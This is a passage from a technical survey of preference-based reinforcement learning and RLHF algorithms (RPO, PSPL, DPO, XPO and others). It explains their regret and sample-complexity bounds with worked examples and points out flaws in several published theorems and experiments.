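$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\;\hat w^\top(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi'))+\beta_t\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V^{-1}},$$

where $\beta_t$ is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid. In the example, crossing the rug has an estimated advantage of 0, but with a radius of 2 its advantage could plausibly be as high as 2, so an optimistic robot tries it. The rule is statistically sound, but it requires maximising a convex function over all the ways a policy can divide its time between states. That problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

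### Sampling a reward instead of searching for one

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search by adding random noise to the fitted reward. Their algorithm, randomised preference optimization (RPO), works as follows:

1. It fits $\hat w$ to the answers so far.
2. It draws random weights $\tilde w$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\beta_t^2V^{-1}$.
3. It gives the reward defined by $\tilde w$ to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which returns a policy.
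4. It asks a rater to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

Because $\tilde w$ is a reward function, any standard algorithm can handle step 3. The noise is largest where the learner has learned least from the answers. In the example with $\beta_t = 2$, the sampled rug weight is positive half the time, so the robot often tries the rug. The sampled puddle weight is positive only about 0.6% of the time. Posterior sampling explores in a similar way, and the next section starts it from old labels.

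The samples are deliberately more spread out than the confidence ellipsoid. With *d* features, a typical sample is about √*d* times as far from $\hat w$ as the ellipsoid's boundary. This ensures that, with probability of at least about 8.5%, the sampled weights make some policy look at least as good as the most optimistic weights in the ellipsoid would. A fixed chance of optimism is enough for the proof, but the wider spread costs an extra factor of √*d*. The regret is at most of the order

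$$\sqrt{\kappa\,d^3\,T}.$$

Apart from constants and logarithms, RPO's bound is smaller than LPbRL's $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ whenever $\kappa$ is larger than $d$. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives an earlier randomised algorithm that has a bound of $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$ and requires the environment's dynamics to be linear in known features. With ten features, RPO's bound is about 32 times smaller than Wu and Sun's.

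RPO's guarantee assumes that step 3 always returns a nearly optimal policy. Algorithms that ensure this exist for small or linear problems, but the deep reinforcement learning methods used on harder tasks don't ensure it. RPO also has to train a policy in every round, which can be slow.

The same paper has a version for designers who care only about the final policy, which samples the weights around zero instead of around $\hat w$. It explores regardless of which behaviour looks good, so its cumulative regret can grow in proportion to *T*. At the end, it averages all the fitted weights and trains one policy on the result. It needs on the order of κ*d*³/ε² rounds to reduce that policy's simple regret to ε. Whether one algorithm can achieve both guarantees is an open question.

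### Asking in batches

RPO asks the rater for a preference in every round, even if the new pair resembles many earlier ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore developed a second version, LRPO-OD, which collects pairs in a batch and asks about them only once they are informative enough together. It measures this information by the determinant of the design matrix, which grows as the confidence ellipsoid shrinks. When the determinant has grown by a factor of 1 + *C*, the batch ends and several raters can compare its pairs at the same time.

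In the two-feature example, the determinant starts at 10 × 1 = 10. With *C* = 1, the batch ends when the determinant exceeds 20. Nine more pairs that differ only in the puddle feature raise it to 19, and one pair that differs in the rug feature then raises it to 19 × 2 = 38.

LRPO-OD chooses which pairs to ask about using *D-optimal design*, a statistical method that chooses measurements to make this determinant as large as possible. At each step, it picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and it stops when the determinant reaches the value it would have after asking about all ten pairs once. Here the rug pair is always the best choice. Asking about it three times gives 10 × 4 = 40, so LRPO-OD needs only three questions instead of ten.

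This calculation assumes that each answer to a repeated question has independent noise. That is plausible if different people answer, but one person who sees the same two clips three times will probably give the same answer. Like disagreement queries, the design doesn't account for whether an answer could change the best policy.

The batches increase the regret bound only by a constant factor of about √(1 + *C*). If each trajectory's feature vector has length at most *L*, the number of batches is at most

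$$\frac{d}{\ln(1+C)}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

With two features, *L* = 1, *C* = 1 and λ close to 1, this is about 25 batches over 10,000 rounds.

### How many answers a learner needs

Batching reduces interruptions, but in the worst case the number of questions must still grow in proportion to *T*. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that, for one-step decisions with *A* actions, any learner that guarantees regret of order √(*AT*) must ask on the order of *T* questions on some problem.

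In the hard problem, the best action is better than the others by only Δ = √(*A*/*T*). With four actions and 10,000 rounds, Δ is 0.02. Choosing a wrong action in every round loses 200 in total, which equals √(*AT*), so the learner can't ignore the difference. But distinguishing such close actions takes on the order of *A*/Δ² = 10,000 comparisons. If Δ were 0.2, the same formula would give only 100 comparisons.

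Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, takes advantage of easier problems by asking a question only when more than one action could still be the best in the current situation. Its regret bound grows no faster than √*T* in the worst case. When the best action is better than the others by a clear margin Δ, the number of questions grows with 1/Δ², and the learner doesn't need to know Δ in advance. The same rule extends to longer tasks if an expert can compare two actions at each step by how well the expert would do after each one. The learner can then outperform the expert, because the comparison may reveal a better action than the expert's own choice.

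### One task and 150 answers

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with preferences simulated from the true reward. Each run had 30 rounds, and each round produced five pairs of trajectories, so RPO made at most 150 queries. RPO, LRPO-OD and a batched version that queried every pair all performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest return with the fewest queries.

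The agent trained on the true reward received 4,915,200 reward values, while RPO received 150 answers. These figures count only labels. RPO's agents also practised extensively in the simulator using the learned reward, and the learner knew in advance which features the reward depends on.

The experiment supports the batched design, but it used only one easy task and no human raters. It also had no baseline using an equally small random selection of pairs. In earlier sections, random questions often did as well as carefully chosen ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from D-optimal design. The researchers also set the amount of noise with a simple formula instead of the radius in the proof.

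### Removing κ from the leading term

The bounds for LPbRL and RPO cover the worst case, in which the outcomes of comparisons are nearly certain and provide little information. A learner that compares good options with each other should rarely face such comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this observation to prove a guarantee for one-step decisions in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

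Their algorithm, SI-CDB, takes the action *a* with the highest fitted reward $\hat r$. It then chooses a second action *b*, together with a reward function *r* that is still consistent with the answers, to maximise

$$\hat r(b)+2\big[(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))-(r(a)-r(b))\big].$$

The first term favours a good second action. The second term favours an action whose advantage over *a* could plausibly be much larger than the fitted reward predicts.

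The round's regret is the sum of both actions' losses. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the regret is 0.4 and the gap between the actions' rewards is 0.2. The gap cannot exceed the regret, so as the learner improves, it compares actions that are closer in reward and the answers become more informative. A small loss for *a* alone would not ensure this, because *b* could still be far worse.

For rewards that are linear in *d* features and lie between −*B* and *B*, the regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order

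$$d\sqrt{BT}+\frac{d^2B^2}{[\sigma'(2B)]^2}.$$

The factor that grows exponentially with the reward range now appears only in the second term, which barely grows with *T*. With two features and reward gaps of up to 5, that term is still about 570,000, and the first term overtakes it only after roughly 32 billion rounds, if constants and logarithms are ignored. The result establishes how regret grows in the long run, but it provides little information about learning from a few hundred answers. SI-CDB also has to search over all plausible reward functions in every round, which is computationally demanding.

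The language-model algorithm of Chen and colleagues relies on the same principle, but applies optimism to the chance of beating a comparison response rather than to the reward itself. It periodically replaces the policy that its responses compete against. If a response's reward exceeds the comparison's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20$R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in the chance of winning. Keeping the comparison policy up to date therefore lets a learner turn a guarantee about winning into one about reward without an exponential factor.

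### When one answer per trajectory is not enough

LPbRL and RPO need few comparisons partly because they assume the return is linear in known features. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small departure from this assumption can make learning exponentially harder. They study learners that see only a trajectory's total reward, and extend their main algorithm to preferences.

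In their example, an agent picks a direction *a* from a list of *N* directions in *d* dimensions, and one of these, *v*, is secretly the best. The agent receives two rewards:

$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[\max(0,\,a^\top v-b)+a^\top v+1\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-a^\top v\big].$$

Each reward on its own indicates how close *a* is to *v*, so an agent that sees both can find *v* in on the order of *d*²/ε² episodes. In the total, the two $a^\top v$ terms cancel. If *b* is high enough, every direction except *v* returns exactly 2/3 and *v* returns slightly more, so the total for any other direction does not indicate how close it is to *v*.

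Comparisons don't help either. Unless one of the two trajectories uses *v*, both have the same return and the rater picks each with probability 1/2. The learner has to try the directions two at a time, and their number can grow exponentially with *d*. With the settings in the proof, there can be about 25,000 directions for *d* = 50 and 640 million for *d* = 100.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also prove an upper bound that depends on *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible single dataset would cover every policy the learner might consider. If coverability is *C*, episodes have *H* steps, and the learner's classes of reward and value functions are suitable, the number of comparisons needed grows like *CH*³/ε². This is consistent with the hard example, where *C* is as large as the number of directions. The bound is still large when the rater's answers are nearly certain. For returns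 between 0 and 1, one of its constants is $4e^{2\beta}/\beta^2$, which is about 30 when β = 1 and 3,500 when β = 5.

The algorithm chooses its reward function and its value function together, looking for an optimistic pair that fits the data. Fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can fail, as another example with total rewards shows. The agent's first step makes no difference, and at the second step it chooses between two actions:

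| Reward function | First step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Both functions give a total of 0.39 for action 2. If the learner fits the wrong one, it keeps taking action 2, and every total it sees is consistent with that function. It therefore never corrects the mistake and loses 0.01 in every episode. A learner that chooses the reward function optimistically picks the true one, because it gives a total of 0.40 for action 1. The learner then tries action 1 and finds that this total is correct.

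## Starting online queries from an offline preference dataset: PSPL

The learners in the previous section start with no preference data. More often, a designer has some old comparisons and can collect new ones. The learner can pool all the answers and fit one reward if the old raters understood the task, but if they misunderstood part of it, their answers repeat the same mistake. Collecting more answers from them then makes the learner more confident but no more accurate. Two algorithms by the same four researchers, warmPref-PS and PSPL, start online learning from old labels and use a model of the rater to decide how much weight to give them.

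### Firm answers and correct ones

As in the previous section, the true return of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of *d* known features, $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$. The rater doesn't know the weights θ. They have weights of their own, ϑ, and answer according to the logistic model with those:

$$P(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\vartheta^\top(\phi(\tau_0)-\phi(\tau_1))\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\;I/\lambda^2).$$

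As before, β is the rater's decisiveness. Each of the rater's weights differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ.

Suppose the only unknown in the small robot example is the value of crossing the rug, which is really +1. A rater with λ = 10 has a 95% chance of valuing it between 0.8 and 1.2. Among raters with λ = 1, about one in six thinks crossing the rug is harmful, and if β is high, that rater rejects it almost every time. Errors from a low β cancel out over many answers, but the error from a low λ does not, because it is fixed before the first question and affects every answer.

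λ can be low even when no one is mistaken. For example, if the old labels come from the general public and the agent has to serve one particular user, λ measures how closely that user's preferences match the public's.

### warmPref-PS: old comparisons and new scores

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simplest case, in which an agent repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list. The offline data are comparisons between actions, but in the online phase the agent receives a numerical score for each action it takes, which is the action's true reward plus noise.

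Their algorithm, warmPref-PS, uses *posterior sampling*. The learner keeps a probability distribution over θ. In each round it draws one set of weights from this distribution, takes the action that would be best under those weights and updates the distribution with the score. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given the data so far. The old comparisons come in before the first round, when they turn the original prior $\nu_0$ into an *informed prior*:

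$$\nu_1(\theta)\;\propto\;P(\text{old labels}\mid\theta)\;\nu_0(\theta).$$

A one-dimensional example shows how much the old labels can contribute. Suppose θ is a single number with a standard normal prior. Unlimited labels reveal ϑ exactly if β is known, but ϑ is only one noisy measurement of θ, with variance 1/λ². The remaining variance of θ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda^2},$$

which is 0.5 at λ = 1 and about 0.01 at λ = 10. If each score also has a noise variance of 1, then *n* scores reduce the variance to 1/(1 + λ² + *n*). Unlimited labels from a rater with λ = 1 are therefore worth exactly one score, and unlimited labels from a rater with λ = 10 are worth 100. The scores depend on θ itself, so with enough of them the learner recovers from any mistake the rater made.

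In simulations with ten actions, four features and 100 rounds, even five comparisons from a "mediocre" rater with β = 5 cut cumulative regret by 25% to 50%. Regret fell further with more labels, a higher β or a higher λ. The default rater had λ = 100, so each of the rater's weights differed from the true weight by only about 0.01.

The accompanying theory is less convincing. One result gives the number of labels needed to identify the better of two actions. If both are equally likely to be better, the true gap is *g* and the permitted chance of error is ε, the formula reduces to ln((1 − ε)/ε)/(β*g*). For ε = 0.05 and β*g* = 1 this is 2.9, which implies that three labels are enough. That is true if all three agree, but the majority of three labels picks the wrong action 18% of the time, and a majority vote needs 11 labels to bring the error below 5%.

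The regret bound has a similar weakness. Its proof relies on a set of actions shrinking as the labels improve. The set contains every action that has won at least one comparison or never appeared in the data. With β = 100 and the other settings at their defaults, the proof's upper bound on the expected size of this set is 0.87 actions, but the set always contains at least one.

### PSPL: two samples, two policies, one comparison

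*Posterior sampling for preference learning*, or PSPL, extends the idea to trajectories and replaces the scores with new comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues presented it at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the learner knows neither the reward nor the dynamics η. PSPL works as follows:

1. It uses the old labels to form an informed prior over θ, and the moves in the old trajectories to form one over η.
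2. It draws two complete worlds, $(\hat\theta^{(0)},\hat\eta^{(0)})$ and $(\hat\theta^{(1)},\hat\eta^{(1)})$, and finds the best policy for each.
3. It runs both policies for one episode and asks the rater which trajectory is better.
4. It updates both distributions and returns to step 2.
5. After *K* episodes, it outputs the best policy for the most probable θ and η.

PSPL estimates the dynamics just by counting outcomes. Suppose the floor is slippery, and in the recordings, 18 of 20 attempts to move up from a certain square worked and the other two ended in the puddle. If PSPL starts with a count of one for each outcome, it estimates the chance of slipping at 3/22, or 14%. The rater's competence doesn't affect this estimate.

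PSPL updates its belief about the reward as in the rug example. Suppose crossing the rug is worth either +1 or −1, both equally likely at first, and the rater knows which and has β = 1. Each offline answer in favour of the route across the rug multiplies the odds that crossing is worth +1 by *e* ≈ 2.7, and each answer against it divides them by the same factor. If the dataset contains two more answers for than against, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so PSPL starts its online phase with an 88% probability that crossing is worth +1.

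This example also shows how PSPL can waste questions. The two sampled worlds differ about the rug in only 21% of episodes. In the other 79%, the robot takes the same route twice, so the rater's answer carries no information. Without the old labels, the samples would differ half the time. Top-two Thompson sampling, the method that inspired PSPL, avoids this problem by redrawing the second candidate until it differs from the first, but PSPL keeps whatever pair it draws.

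*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used this loop in an algorithm called DPS, which samples two policies per episode, requests one comparison and infers which steps led to the preference. PSPL adds the informed prior and the model of rater competence, and is designed for low simple regret instead of low cumulative regret.

### Three loss terms and some deliberate noise

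The posterior over θ has no closed form because the logistic likelihood is not conjugate to a Gaussian prior. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore approximate it by *Bayesian bootstrapping*. The learner starts with a loss that the most probable parameters minimise, perturbs it at random and minimises the perturbed loss. Each perturbation gives a different minimiser, which serves as one sample from the approximate posterior.

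Let $x_t$ be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one in online episode *t*, and $\bar x_n$ the same difference for old pair *n*. The three terms are

$$L_1=-\sum_{t}\Big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\vartheta^\top x_t)+\log P_\eta(\text{moves in episode }t)\Big],$$

$$L_2=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\beta\,\vartheta^\top\bar x_n),$$

$$L_3=\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\|\theta-\vartheta\|^2+\frac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0)-\log\chi_0(\eta).$$

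$L_1$ fits the new answers and the observed moves, and $L_2$ fits the old answers. $L_3$ keeps the true weights θ close to the rater's weights ϑ, with a strength that depends on λ. It also keeps θ and η close to their original priors, $\mathcal N(\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$ and $\chi_0$.

To perturb the loss, PSPL keeps each new answer with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and adds random noise to the prior term. The noise matters when the answers are unanimous. If a rater prefers route A in all three comparisons with route C, then dropping one of the answers leaves the same unanimous verdict, and only the noise in $L_3$ gives the samples any spread. (The perturbed $L_3$ in the PSPL paper lacks the factor λ², which the warmPref-PS paper includes, so anyone who implements the method should put it back.)

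With many answers, keeping each one with probability *p* gives samples whose standard deviation is √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times the standard error of the fitted weights. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, the value in warmPref-PS. The samples have 82% of the right spread at 0.6 and 58% at 0.75, so PSPL explores less than true posterior sampling would. The researchers chose these probabilities because they performed best in their tests.

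### What one rater can never reveal

The true weights θ appear only in $L_3$. Old and new answers alike depend on ϑ, because the same rater gives both, so an answer can change the estimate of θ only by changing the estimate of ϑ. With a standard normal prior, the loss is lowest at

$$\theta=\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}\,\vartheta.$$

PSPL's best estimate of the reward is thus the rater's reward, scaled down. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, so the final policy does what the rater appears to want. λ affects this policy only slightly, by changing how strongly the prior constrains the estimate of ϑ.

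To see what this costs, suppose there are two policies, the first returns θ more than the second, and θ has a standard normal prior. After unlimited answers the learner knows ϑ and picks the first policy if ϑ is positive. Its average loss is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\Big).$$

| λ | Variance of θ that remains | Chance of picking the worse policy | Average loss |
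|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.002 |

Asking this rater more questions before or during the online phase cannot reduce these losses. PSPL still keeps exploring because θ remains uncertain. Its samples of θ continue to vary, so it keeps proposing both policies and asking for a comparison whose outcome it can already predict.

Another drawback of the bootstrapped version is that it outputs the policy for one last random sample instead of the most probable parameters. If its samples match the true posterior, this raises the average loss at λ = 1 from 0.117 to 0.199. A designer can avoid this increase by switching off the perturbation for the final policy.

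Adding raters can reduce the error that remains however many labels one rater gives. The loss extends to a group in which each rater has their own ϑ, β and λ. If the raters' errors are independent, unlimited labels from 100 people with λ = 1 leave a variance of 1/101, about the same as labels from one person with λ = 10. The dataset must then record who gave each answer, and averaging does not remove a misconception that all the raters share.

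### The simple-regret theorem

Agnihotri and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, PSPL's simple regret after *K* episodes is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}\big)-\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}}},\qquad \delta_2=2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}+e^{-\frac N4(1-\gamma)^3},$$

for *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and *N* old labels. The factor δ₂ stands for the chance that a policy derived from the old labels alone is not optimal. It depends on γ, a limit on the probability that the rater picks the wrong trajectory of a pair:

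$$\gamma=\exp\Big(-\frac{\beta B\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,N)}}{\lambda}-\beta\Delta_{\min}\Big)+\frac1N.$$

Here *B* bounds the size of a trajectory's features, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference in true return between the two trajectories of any pair in the offline dataset.

The sign of the λ term cannot be right. As λ falls towards zero, the first term of γ vanishes, so the formula implies that the least knowledgeable raters are the most accurate. The λ term has a plus sign in the proof until the final step, as does the matching term in the warmPref-PS paper. The table compares the two signs for 1,000 labels with β = 3, *d* = 4, *B* = 1 and $\Delta_{\min}$ = 1.

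| λ | γ with the printed minus | γ with a plus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.057 |

A rater with β = 3 who knows the true reward exactly still picks the worse trajectory 4.7% of the time when the gap is 1. All three values in the middle column are below 4.7%.

Correcting the sign does not fix the theorem, because the λ term then grows with *N* and the bound is vacuous once γ exceeds 1. With the table's settings, this happens at λ = 3 once there are 20 labels. The growth comes from how the proof chooses its safety margin, since extra labels do no harm in themselves. The bound is also very sensitive to $\Delta_{\min}$. A single pair of equally good trajectories in the dataset makes $\Delta_{\min}$ zero, which puts γ above 1 for every rater.

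With the printed sign, the bound goes to zero as *N* grows, for any λ. That contradicts the two-policy example, where a rater with λ = 1 leaves an average loss of 0.117 after unlimited labels. The contradiction arises with or without the example's Gaussian prior, whenever the rater's own weights leave some doubt about which policy is better. For a grid the size of the small robot's (nine states, four actions and 20 steps) with rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a bound of about 10⁻⁵² after 1,000 old labels from the table's λ = 1 rater and 1,000 episodes, with δ₁ = 0.05. Without the factor δ₂, the bound would be 186, although no policy can lose more than 20.

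The bound also goes to zero as *K* grows, which would require the online answers to correct the rater's errors. They can't, because they come from the same rater. The bound still goes to zero because a step in the proof limits the difference between the sampled world and the real one by the error in the dynamics alone, even though the two also differ in reward. If the dynamics were known, that limit would be zero even for a learner that knew nothing about the reward.

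The policy that the proof derives from the old labels can also avoid the actions that the rater favoured. For each state and step, the proof counts how often each action appears in preferred trajectories and subtracts how often it appears in rejected ones. If a state's net counts add up to a high enough total, the policy takes the action with the highest net count. Otherwise it picks at random among the actions whose net count is not positive. Every trajectory of the small robot starts in the same square, so that square appears equally often in preferred and rejected trajectories, and its total is always zero, which is too low. The policy therefore picks its first move at random from those that the rater did not favour.

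PSPL never uses this policy, and none of these problems prevents the algorithm from working. But because of them, the theorem doesn't reliably estimate how much old labels help, so the case for PSPL depends on its experiments.

### RiverSwim and MountainCar

The first experiments used two small standard problems. In RiverSwim, an agent on a short chain of states can drift downstream for a small reward or try to swim upstream for a much larger one. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must build speed by rolling back and forth. A simulated rater answered all the questions, and each result is an average over five runs.

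PSPL's regret fell substantially when the rater had a higher λ or β. With λ and β fixed, regret also fell as the number of old labels grew, even for a rater with β = 5. This is the clearest evidence that old labels help, because only the size of the dataset changed.

The comparison with other algorithms is harder to interpret. PSPL, with 1,000 old labels from a rater with λ = 50 and β = 10, had lower regret than both DPS and LPbRL, the confidence-set algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. But LPbRL cannot use old data, so some or all of its disadvantage may come from starting without those 1,000 labels. Comparing it with a version of PSPL that also started without old data would have been fairer.

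DPS is the better baseline because it was also given the old data. PSPL still had an advantage, since it was given the rater's β and λ and used the exact model that generated the answers, while DPS has no model of competence. The comparison with DPO and IPO, the language-model methods from an earlier section, is uneven in the opposite way to the one with LPbRL, because DPO and IPO learned only from the old labels, while PSPL could also collect new ones.

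### When the learner misjudges the rater

In practice, the learner doesn't know β and λ. The researchers suggest estimating β either by maximum likelihood or from the entropy of the actions in the old data. The second method sets β to a constant divided by that entropy, on the grounds that a decisive rater produces a less even spread of actions. In a test with warmPref-PS, both estimates led to more regret than the true β did, but less than ignoring the old labels.

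λ is a different matter. One rater provides one draw of ϑ, and a single draw says almost nothing about how far such draws usually are from the truth. With several raters, the learner could estimate λ from how much their weights differ, provided that their errors are independent.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that an exact λ is unnecessary because PSPL tolerates a wrong one. They tested this by generating labels with λ = 1,000 and giving PSPL a different value. They did the same for β, whose true value was 10, and also tried a rater who always picks the higher-scoring trajectory. PSPL performed worse the further the given values were from the true ones, but it still beat the baselines in every case.

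The λ test mainly covers underestimating λ, which is the harmless mistake. A rater with λ = 1,000 is almost perfectly informed, so a learner that underestimates λ only trusts good labels too little. Trusting a badly informed rater too much is the dangerous mistake, and testing for it would require a low true λ. The simulated results also cannot show whether real raters' mistakes resemble independent Gaussian errors. For instance, a person who overlooks the puddle makes one large error in one weight.

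### Pick-a-Pic

The largest experiment, on image generation, used 50,000 human choices from Pick-a-Pic as PSPL's offline preference dataset. Pick-a-Pic contains more than 500,000 such choices, each between two images generated from the same prompt. The image generator starts from random noise and removes it over 50 steps, so the researchers treated those steps as a trajectory and the noise predicted at each step as an action.

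The reward model had only three features per step: how well the finished image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise, and the time. Time adds up to the same total for every image, so it cancels in each comparison. That left only two weights to estimate from the answers, too few to describe much of what people like about a picture.

New answers came from a simulated expert whose scores combined two automatic measures of image quality, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers evaluated the final images with the same combination, so the new source was right by definition. Unlike in the theory, the old answers came from a different source, so the new answers could correct them, as the numerical scores do in warmPref-PS. Higher final rewards show that PSPL is good at finding images that the automatic measures rate highly, but not that the people who supplied the old labels would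 like those images.

PSPL reached higher rewards than DPS on the sample prompts the researchers show, again over five runs, and took about as long to train (3.7 hours against 3.5). They left out LPbRL because its search required too much computation. Each group of similar prompts had 100,000 online episodes with one simulated answer each, twice the number of offline labels in the whole experiment. The researchers studied this problem because online answers from people are scarce, but only an automatic rater could supply answers at that volume.

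## How much offline data saves in online queries: HPO and BRIDGE

PSPL's theorem gives no reliable estimate of how much old data helps, but two other analyses try to provide one. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add old preference labels to the new ones an online learner collects. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026) starts from an expert's demonstrations instead. The value of old data depends on what it leaves out, and the clearest account of that comes from work on language models.

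### A response that nobody compared

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of learning from the same fixed labels. One, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the labelled pairs alone. The other, a two-stage method, fits a reward model to the labels, then samples new responses from the policy during training and scores them with that model.

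Suppose the reference policy $\pi_0$ produces only responses 1 and 2, so no labelled pair contains response 3. A DPO policy implies a reward of $\alpha\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ for each response, up to a constant, where α is the weight of the penalty for deviating from $\pi_0$. If α = 0.1 and the implied rewards of responses 1 and 2 are each 0.1 too low, both responses have $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 63% goes to response 3. We cannot detect the error from the labels because it is the same for both responses.

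Song and colleagues prove that DPO's loss is at most of the order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implied rewards on responses from the reference policy $\pi_0$, and $C$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over all responses $y$ and policies $\pi$. If the reference policy produces some response with probability one in a million, $C$ is at least a million. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee when $C$ is infinite.

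The two-stage method needs less because, with a bounded reward, the penalty limits how much more likely any response can become, as in the analysis of greedy learning. The policy therefore never produces response 3 if the reference never does. If the learned reward lies between −*R* and *R*, the policy can make a response at most $e^{2R/\alpha}$ times as likely as the reference does, and the data only have to cover policies within that limit. With *R* = 1, this factor is 55 at α = 0.5 but 485 million at α = 0.1, so the advantage can disappear when the penalty is weak.

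*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) restates the result as a claim that online methods need coverage of only the best policy. The theorem does not show this, and Song and colleagues conjecture that such coverage is not enough. "Online" here means that the learner samples new responses, without anyone answering new preference queries.

To get part of the benefit without a reward model, Song and colleagues added to DPO a penalty estimated from fresh samples. Their method, HyPO, is unrelated to Bose and colleagues' HPO. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate (from 44.4% to 50.5%) and reduced divergence from the reference policy (from 69 to 49). It still won less often than the two-stage method.

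The best response can also be missing from the comparisons, and shared features can reveal this. Let three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), with true weights of 1 and 10, so their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights in reverse order, which would make the third response the worst.) Comparisons of the first two show that the second is better by 4.5, and the features imply that the third is better than the second by the same amount. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, DPO raises the probability of the third response from 33% to 99% and lowers the probabilities of the two that raters saw. When Song and colleagues removed the shared features in a simulation, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses, but it had no information about which were good.

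### Why new questions need a bonus

New labels can fill such gaps, but only if the learner produces the missing response. The simplest approach, online DPO, repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, has them compared and retrains on the result. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even with two possible responses. If the reference policy rarely produces the better one, then with constant probability every policy it trains falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\alpha)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at α = 0.02 and 134,000 at α = 0.01.

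Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\;+\;\omega\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau_i).$$

The responses $\tilde\tau_i$ come from the reference policy, and ω sets the size of the bonus. Minimising the second term makes those familiar responses less likely. This amounts to optimism because, by the identity behind DPO, a response's reward is $\alpha\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ plus a constant, which is the highest penalised value any policy can reach. If a familiar response's reward is fixed, lowering its probability raises the constant, so better responses must exist elsewhere.

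Suppose the reference gives a familiar response 99% of the time and an unfamiliar one 1% of the time, with α = 0.1. A policy that chooses them equally often implies that the unfamiliar response is better by 0.46, and one that chooses the unfamiliar response 99% of the time implies a gap of 0.92. The bonus favours the second policy until the labels contradict that larger gap.

In each round, XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference. Its loss after *T* rounds scales as $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverability from the section on online querying, here applied to whole trajectories. In the two-response problem, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, however rarely the reference produces the better response. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$ for returns between 0 and *R*, and it requires deterministic dynamics. Text generation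 meets this requirement because each new word extends the response.

### Optimism about one comparison, questions about another

Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that these bonuses can lead to poorly chosen questions. They start with VPO, a close relative of XPO. VPO uses optimistic estimates of how much better each response might be than those of a fixed comparison policy, but it draws both responses in a question from the current policy.

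Suppose response A has reward 1, responses B and C have reward 0, the reference is uniform, and the comparison policy always gives A. With probability 4/9, the first question does not include A. VPO then treats B or C as potentially far better than A and almost stops producing A. It keeps comparing B and C, which reveals nothing about A. If the largest possible reward is ten times α, VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing ½ or more in every round from the second to the 11,000th.

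XPO avoids this trap by comparing new responses with the reference, but that fails when the reference is poor. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 10 and 8, and the reference gives the first almost always and each of the others once in 10,000 times. Both good responses beat the first almost every time, so the comparisons barely distinguish them. Li and Yan prove that the loss can stay above 0.01 for 10,000 rounds, with a probability of at least 1/64. Both bounds are small, so the example shows that the problem exists but not that it causes large losses in practice.

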